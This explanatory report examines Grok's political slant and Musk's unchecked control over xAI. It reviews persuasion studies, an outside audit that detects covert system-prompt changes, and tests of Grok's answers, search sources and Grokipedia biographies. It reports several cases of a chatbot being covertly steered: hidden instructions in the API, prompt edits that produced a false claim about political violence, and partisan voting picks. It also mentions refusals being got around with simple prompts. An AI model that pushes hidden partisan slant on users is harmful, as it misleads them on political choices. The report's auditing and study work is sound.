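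In both papers, however, the researchers told the models to persuade. There is no evidence that Musk or xAI has told Grok to do this, and asking a chatbot to check a news story is different from hearing it argue for a candidate. The experiments also measured opinions and intentions, not votes, and they don't show that Grok's ordinary answers have changed anyone's mind.

A smaller experiment comes closer to what critics of Grok fear. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT a liberal or conservative slant and had 299 Democrats and Republicans use it while they formed opinions on obscure policies and divided a city budget. Participants from both parties moved toward the slant of the model they used. A chatbot can apparently influence people without being told to persuade them, although this study did not test Grok either.

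Newspaper and television owners have always had this kind of influence, and some use it openly. In February 2025 Jeff Bezos announced that the opinion pages of The Washington Post, which he owns, would defend "personal liberties and free markets". DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, estimated that the arrival of Fox News on local cable systems raised the Republican share of the presidential vote there by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. Democracies have tolerated this influence, partly because people can choose another paper or channel. Grok users can similarly switch to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in seconds.

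This reply works well for people who chose the Grok app but less well for people on X, who see Grok's answers under other people's posts unless they block the account or leave the network. Critics can also document a newspaper's slant by reading the whole paper, but they can't read most conversations with a chatbot because those are private.

### Who could overrule Musk

All of this would matter less if someone at the company could stop a bad decision by Musk. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors in its filing that he would control the outcome of shareholder votes. Its Class A shares, which it sold to the public, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Musk held 85.1 percent of the votes before the sale, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The banks then bought all the extra shares on offer, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies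 Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). That left him with about 82.3 percent, by the filing's calculation.

SpaceX's Class B holders alone elect 51 percent of the board, and Musk owns most of the Class B stock. His overall voting majority lets him elect the other directors too. Only Class B holders can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive, so in practice he can't be removed unless he votes for it. Nasdaq classes SpaceX as a "controlled company", which exempts it from rules such as the requirement to have a majority of independent directors. SpaceX told investors that it intended to use such exemptions.

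Outside shareholders would find it hard to put a proposal about Grok to a vote. For most kinds of proposal, they must have held 3 percent of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, for six months, and they must canvass the holders of at least 67 percent of the votes. Musk could then defeat the proposal with his own shares.

Kim alleges in his lawsuit that in June 2025, while he was an xAI employee, he and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, began to examine Grok's political bias and whether it treated racial groups differently. Kim first got a research manager's approval because the topic was sensitive at xAI. He says he found that the model systematically discriminated against certain racial groups because of how xAI had trained it. In August he sent a report to the legal department, and he later presented the findings to Musk. The complaint doesn't give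 figures, name the groups or specify whether the political bias ran left or right.

Kim says he updated Musk on the project on September 12. His supervisor, the xAI cofounder Jimmy Ba, fired him on September 15, in the week of a planned demonstration to the company's leaders. Ba said that the project was "not working out". Hendrycks objected by phone. Kim wrote to Musk that night to ask for his job back and got no answer.

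These are allegations in a suit for damages. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal as *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim had just become president of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks helped to found, so his account and Hendrycks's are not independent.

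The suit also complicates the case against Musk. Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight accuse Ba of ignoring Musk's orders, and say Musk expected proper safety testing and stepped in when Ba tried to avoid tests required in Europe. If that is true, Musk was a check on a reckless manager. But by the same account, an engineer with a complaint about Grok's bias could turn only to Musk, and the account gives no example of anyone overruling him. Staff turnover probably makes it even less likely that anyone would. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that after a series of departures, Musk posted in March 2026 that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

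Founder control isn't unusual, though. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, which also makes AI models. A board with formal power doesn't always prevail, either. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Musk's defenders could add that an owner who can't be fired can resist advertisers, activists and governments. This independence is an advantage if his judgment is good, but it also makes the company more dependent on that judgment.

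### Three remedies

The easiest remedy is to publish the system prompt with a dated log of every change. xAI's own attempt failed in July 2025, when the prompt lines it blamed for Grok's behavior were missing from its public collection. Hidden text in Grok's API, the interface developers use, is another sign that published prompts can be incomplete. A log produced automatically by the live system would be more reliable, but it wouldn't cover the model's weights or the choice of search sources.

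An outside audit does not depend on the company's honesty in the same way. Kröger and Barkett adapted a statistical test that other researchers had designed to detect whether two chatbots use the same prompt. It works as follows:

1. The auditor picks a topic, writes a few general questions about it and puts each one to the chatbot many times. These answers are the baseline.
2. Later, the auditor asks the same questions again, just as often.
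3. Software turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each period, and measures how similar the two averages are.
4. It then shuffles the old and new answers to each question at random, splits them into two groups and measures the similarity again, over and over. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the auditor looks for a change.

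Kröger and Barkett tried the test on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using prompts that made the models answer as believers in a conspiracy theory but told them not to mention it. The test classified 98 to 100 percent of cases correctly from answers to general political questions alone. It also got all 50 comparisons right with Grok 4 and its published prompt, which the researchers altered in 37 comparisons and left unchanged in 13. All 37 used the same alteration, a conservative Christian outlook they had written. They couldn't test the prompt behind the "white genocide" replies because xAI never released it.

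The auditor needs only the model's answers and a baseline from before the change, not access to its weights or prompt. The need for a baseline is a serious limitation, because a model that its developer slanted before release would pass every later test. The method can also flag a change as trivial as a typing error in the prompt, and it doesn't show which way the answers moved. An auditor who tested one topic every day at the 5 percent threshold would get about 18 false alarms a year from a chatbot that never changed. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to prompts, not retraining or new search sources. Grok's answers also change with the news it finds, so an auditor would have to distinguish those changes from steering.

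The US government has tried a third remedy through its own purchases. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Developers can partly meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations, which would also be useful to Grok's critics. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks the rules, the developer may have to pay for the model's removal.

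The order covers only what the government buys, but a developer that wants federal contracts may well adjust the model it sells to everyone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the policy a "civil liberties nightmare" because it lets the government use contracts to push companies toward its own views. The order's wording gives some grounds for that suspicion, since it requires neutrality but names only one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion, as a threat.

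In August 2025 the advocacy group Public Citizen and its allies asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that it failed the standard set by the federal order on AI neutrality. In September the government's purchasing agency agreed to offer Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents each. Officials may have had good reasons, such as the low price and the model's capability. But the order lets them decide what counts as neutral, and their successors will be able to decide differently.

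## What tests show about Grok's politics

Researchers have tested three of the points that Musk and his critics dispute: whether chatbots leaned left to begin with, whether xAI's changes shifted Grok's politics, and whether its answers now follow Musk's views in particular. The results depend heavily on which form of Grok they tested. People on X get a model with xAI's prompt and live search. Most researchers use the API, where they write their own prompt and can switch search off, so the answers they test are often not the ones X users would see.

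### Did chatbots lean left, Grok included?

In the largest study, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that raters saw nearly all the models' responses to 18 of the questions as left-leaning. Democrats saw the slant too, though less strongly than Republicans. Raters placed OpenAI's models furthest left and xAI's second, and found Google's and DeepSeek's close to neutral.

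Those results came out in May 2025. Andrew Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that when the team repeated the test on the major models released by late summer, Grok scored as the most left-leaning. This probably doesn't conflict with xAI's instruction in July that the @grok account make "politically incorrect" claims. The researchers gave every model a short prompt of their own about style and length, so their raters would not have seen the effect of xAI's instructions for X.

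Human raters can report how slanted an answer seems, but not whether it is accurate. Andrew Hall acknowledges that if many people are mistaken about a fact, a correct answer may look slanted to them. The researchers mostly avoided this problem by asking about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. Their study therefore supports Musk's general premise about a left-leaning default, but not his claim that Grok had the facts wrong on political violence.

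In June 2026 The Washington Post put the same questions to six newer models, including Grok 4.3. The models had to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter marked each answer as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Business Today, 2026) reports Grok's score, and *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Mediaite) reports the figures for all six.

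| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (SpaceX) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Schaul counts Grok among the models that cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, but one answer switching from left to right would have produced a tie. Grok's percentages work out to 12 answers on the left, 10 on the right and eight with both, out of 30 questions. Arya, which the right-wing network Gab advertises as built on "conservative principles", still leaned clearly left, so conservative branding is evidently not enough to shift a model's answers.

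Mediaite called Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced models, and Musk's remark that "Grok is balanced" fits the totals. Gemini usually gave both sides within an answer, but Grok gave only one side on 22 of 30 questions, and its totals were balanced because those answers roughly canceled out. Balance across questions is little use to someone who asks only one.

Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect normal use and that Claude usually has more room for context. The word limit surely made some answers more one-sided, although Gemini fit both sides into nearly all of its answers. The Post also asked every question five times and found the shares fairly stable. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the findings. A spokesperson told Miller of Fox News that, by the company's own evaluation, fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias. That evaluation included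 real traffic, and most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with politics.

Two 2025 tests placed Grok 4 closer to the center than Andrew Hall's raters did. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* scored answers on a seven-point scale and placed Grok to the right of most rivals but still left of center. Anthropic asked models for help with matching left-wing and right-wing requests and used software to grade how equally they treated the two. Grok 4 scored 96 percent, compared with 97 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95 for Claude and 89 for GPT-5, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. A model can help both sides equally and still favor one when asked for its opinion, so this score doesn't conflict with a left-leaning result. Hall objects to developers grading bias with their own models, because his team found that models' judgments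 of slant often differ from people's.

Musk was therefore largely right about Grok's default politics in 2025, at least on contested questions of value. Grok 4.3 looks much closer to the middle, but these tests can't measure how much Grok changed, because the Post counted arguments and the earlier study averaged readers' impressions.

### Did xAI's prompts move Grok?

For its September 2025 analysis, The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions through the API. The questions came from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder, the reporters recreated earlier versions of Grok by adding xAI's old system prompts one after another. This method isolates the effect of a prompt well, provided the underlying model stays the same.

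One test question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". Under the July 6 prompt, issued after Musk had publicly called Grok's answer on this subject false, it said the data linked the left to more violent incidents. The new answer contradicted the available counts of attacks and plots, even though xAI had told Grok to support its politically incorrect claims well.

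By July 11, more than half of the answers had shifted to the right, most clearly on the government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, and FlowingData quotes the newspaper as saying that most of these concerned social issues such as abortion and discrimination. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the Hitler posts shifted the answers markedly to the left, and that the company reversed this within days.

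The leftward answers suggest that xAI didn't simply give Grok a list of Musk's opinions, since discrimination is one of the subjects on which he most often complains about "woke" thinking. General instructions to be politically incorrect or to distrust the media seem to have pushed answers in different directions, which the Times took as a sign of the limits Musk faces.

The reporters also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that ran without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is the best evidence that in the summer of 2025 the political shift came from the prompt rather than the model's weights. "Neutral" is relative, since Americans who rated models in the same period considered most of them left-leaning.

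The analysis depended on the prompts that outsiders had, which is its main weakness. At least one of the lines that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts was missing from the company's public collection of prompts, so a reconstruction based only on that collection could miss part of what changed Grok's answers. The analysis also used only 41 questions, which may not reflect how people use Grok on X, where they ask about a particular post, often in the middle of an argument.

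Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had noticeably changed in response to the new politics in Washington. If the news or the public mood had caused that change, Grok's rivals should have changed too.

### The midterm test and Grok's search sources

Two weeks before the November 2026 midterms, the design studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races. Its researchers used the API with web search on and gave the name of the race but no candidates. They added, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding" (Bot Mutiny, *Study*, 2026). They asked about each race three times, for 1,437 answers per model.

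*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) has the fullest count. Grok refused 375 times and chose a candidate from one of the two main parties 1,038 times, picking the Republican in 952 of those answers (92 percent). GPT refused 313 times and picked the Democrat in 1,082 of its 1,111 main-party choices (97 percent). Neither model was just naming the likely winner, since Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts and GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones. According to Parikh, Grok was more likely to suggest the Democrat when the Republican faced a scandal such as claims of sexual harassment.

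The models drew on different sources. Grok's search results included X in 41 percent of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT was more likely to look up health care and abortion and sometimes searched only for the Democrat.

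Convovo then switched search off. In a first sample of 30 races, Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three, while GPT still picked the Democrat in 24. In the full set of 479 races, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. If Grok's weights held a strong Republican preference that the model would output, that preference should have appeared without the web pages. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is "in the weights" and that Grok's comes from its search pattern.

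That explanation is probably right about where the Republican answers came from, but the experiment doesn't settle it. The researchers also supplied the candidates' names and parties in these runs, so they changed two things at once. Running the same list with search on would separate the two effects. A refusal also hides any preference a model has. Grok writes its own search queries, so its weights can influence what it finds. Parikh himself suspects that both models were looking for reasons to justify leans they already had, which fits poorly with the idea that search alone decides Grok's answer.

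A conservative set of sources also doesn't prove that anyone at SpaceXAI wanted Republican answers. Activist groups publish voter guides to tell people whom to vote for, so a search engine may rank them highly for this question. Business ties might also explain part of each model's sources without any political motive, since the same company owns Grok and X, and OpenAI has content deals with the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Musk's donations of more than $445 million to support Republicans in these midterms are evidence of his preferences, but not of an instruction to his engineers.

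Grok could still have received a political instruction. Every request to it carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words and parts of words), or roughly 900 English words, that Convovo had not written and could not read or remove. Much of this text may be a technical description of the search tool, and it could also include safety rules or the current date. Parikh thinks it may contain "hidden instructions", and it is long enough to include political ones, since the lines that xAI blamed in July 2025 were far shorter. Developers could learn a little by comparing the token count with search on and off, because a large drop when search is off would suggest that the text mainly concerns search. Until SpaceXAI publishes the text, researchers can't assume that Grok's API gives them the model without the company's instructions.

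SpaceXAI did not respond in time for the first press report. OpenAI replied that the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and the Grok and ChatGPT apps did refuse to answer the same question. Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts, and the apps' choices largely matched his results. A forced choice shows which option a model picks when pressed, but not how often ordinary users get such advice or how strongly a normal answer leans.

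Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested ChatGPT, but not Grok, with real accounts. In the last days of the midterm campaign, 160 Americans asked ChatGPT about the election. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. But when ChatGPT could use its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved slightly toward the user's own party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, apparently through what they emphasized. A forced-choice test would miss this kind of slant.

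Grok's sources also look different when the question is less pointed. In *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026), five models answered a simple, open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days, which produced more than 15,750 answers. Among news outlets, Grok relied most on The New York Times, GPT on the Associated Press, Claude on Yahoo and Gemini on PBS. The Reuters Institute's *Grok's responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* reports that Grok also relied heavily on media sources in that earlier test.

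Grok still uses legacy media despite Musk's complaints about it. This doesn't refute Convovo's account, because a model can use the Times for news about a race and still take its recommendation from a voter guide. It does show that Grok's search isn't confined to conservative sites, and that a small change in the question can change the sources. Poor sourcing isn't unique to Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 Forum AI test of four leading chatbots, 90 percent of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure doesn't separate factual errors from political slant.

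### Neutral, or Musk's own politics?

A model's shift to the right may reflect the views of Musk, the Republican Party or the sources it finds, and these influences are hard to distinguish when they agree. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* cites Grok's answer on transgender rights in the Post test as a sign of deliberate intervention, because it was exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's public position. Many conservatives hold the same position, though, so the match is weak evidence of Musk's influence in particular. Promptfoo's result is evidence against his influence, since Grok 4 was harsher on Musk's companies than any other model in its test.

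Grokipedia offers a larger body of Grok's writing for this question. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's in February and again in November, when they had 1,614 of them. They used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and measured the lean of each biography in three steps:

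1. They split the biography into sentences.
2. For each sentence, the classifier estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals.
3. They subtracted the second average from the first. A higher result means a more conservative lean.

In February, 89 percent of Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. Democratic biographies hardly differed on average, with about half leaning further right and half further left. This gap between the parties seems to reflect how conservative each politician is, rather than favoritism toward one party. Koch and Posztos had scores for 1,022 politicians, calculated from their votes in Congress, which run from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive). In November, lean rose about twice as steeply with this score on Grokipedia (0.437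 per unit) as on Wikipedia (0.210).

The difference between the encyclopedias is 0.067 plus 0.227 times the politician's score. Grokipedia's biography of a Republican at 0.5 is therefore about 0.18 further right than Wikipedia's, and its biography of a Democrat at −0.5 is about 0.05 further left. There is no difference at about −0.3, among fairly ordinary Democrats. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and doesn't favor a party. The stretching is well supported, but it isn't symmetrical, because a politician exactly in the middle still moves to the right. Musk could call this rightward shift a correction of Wikipedia's slant. He would have more trouble defending the stretching, which makes the biographies of strongly liberal and strongly conservative politicians more partisan.

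The classifier doesn't distinguish between taking a side and describing one. Wikipedia says that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia begins, "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier's probability of a conservative author is almost zero for Wikipedia's text and almost one for Grokipedia's, though a critic of DeWine could have written Grokipedia's words as a plain description. Grokipedia's articles are often longer, which leaves more room for such descriptions, but the slope was also about twice as steep among the pairs closest in length.

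Vlahos, Bied and De Bie used a language model to audit the two encyclopedias' neutrality in July 2026. Koch and Posztos cite that audit among several earlier studies that together found Grokipedia further to the right and less neutral on politicians. Their results are compatible with this, since exaggerating politicians' positions makes an encyclopedia less neutral, and the Republicans' positions shifted more than the Democrats'. Voting records give Koch and Posztos a benchmark that doesn't depend on any model's judgment, but only for people who have served in Congress.

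They also looked for signs of Musk's own preferences. America PAC, his political committee, had spent at least $100,000 on the races of 27 Republicans in the sample. These Republicans' biographies moved 0.172 to the right, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the comparison rules out only an extra shift more than half the size of the one other Republicans get.

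Musk's campaign spending is also a rough guide to his politics, because he may back a candidate mainly to win a seat. A better test of Grok would use issues on which Musk and many Republicans disagree, such as visas for skilled foreign workers, which he has defended against other Trump supporters.
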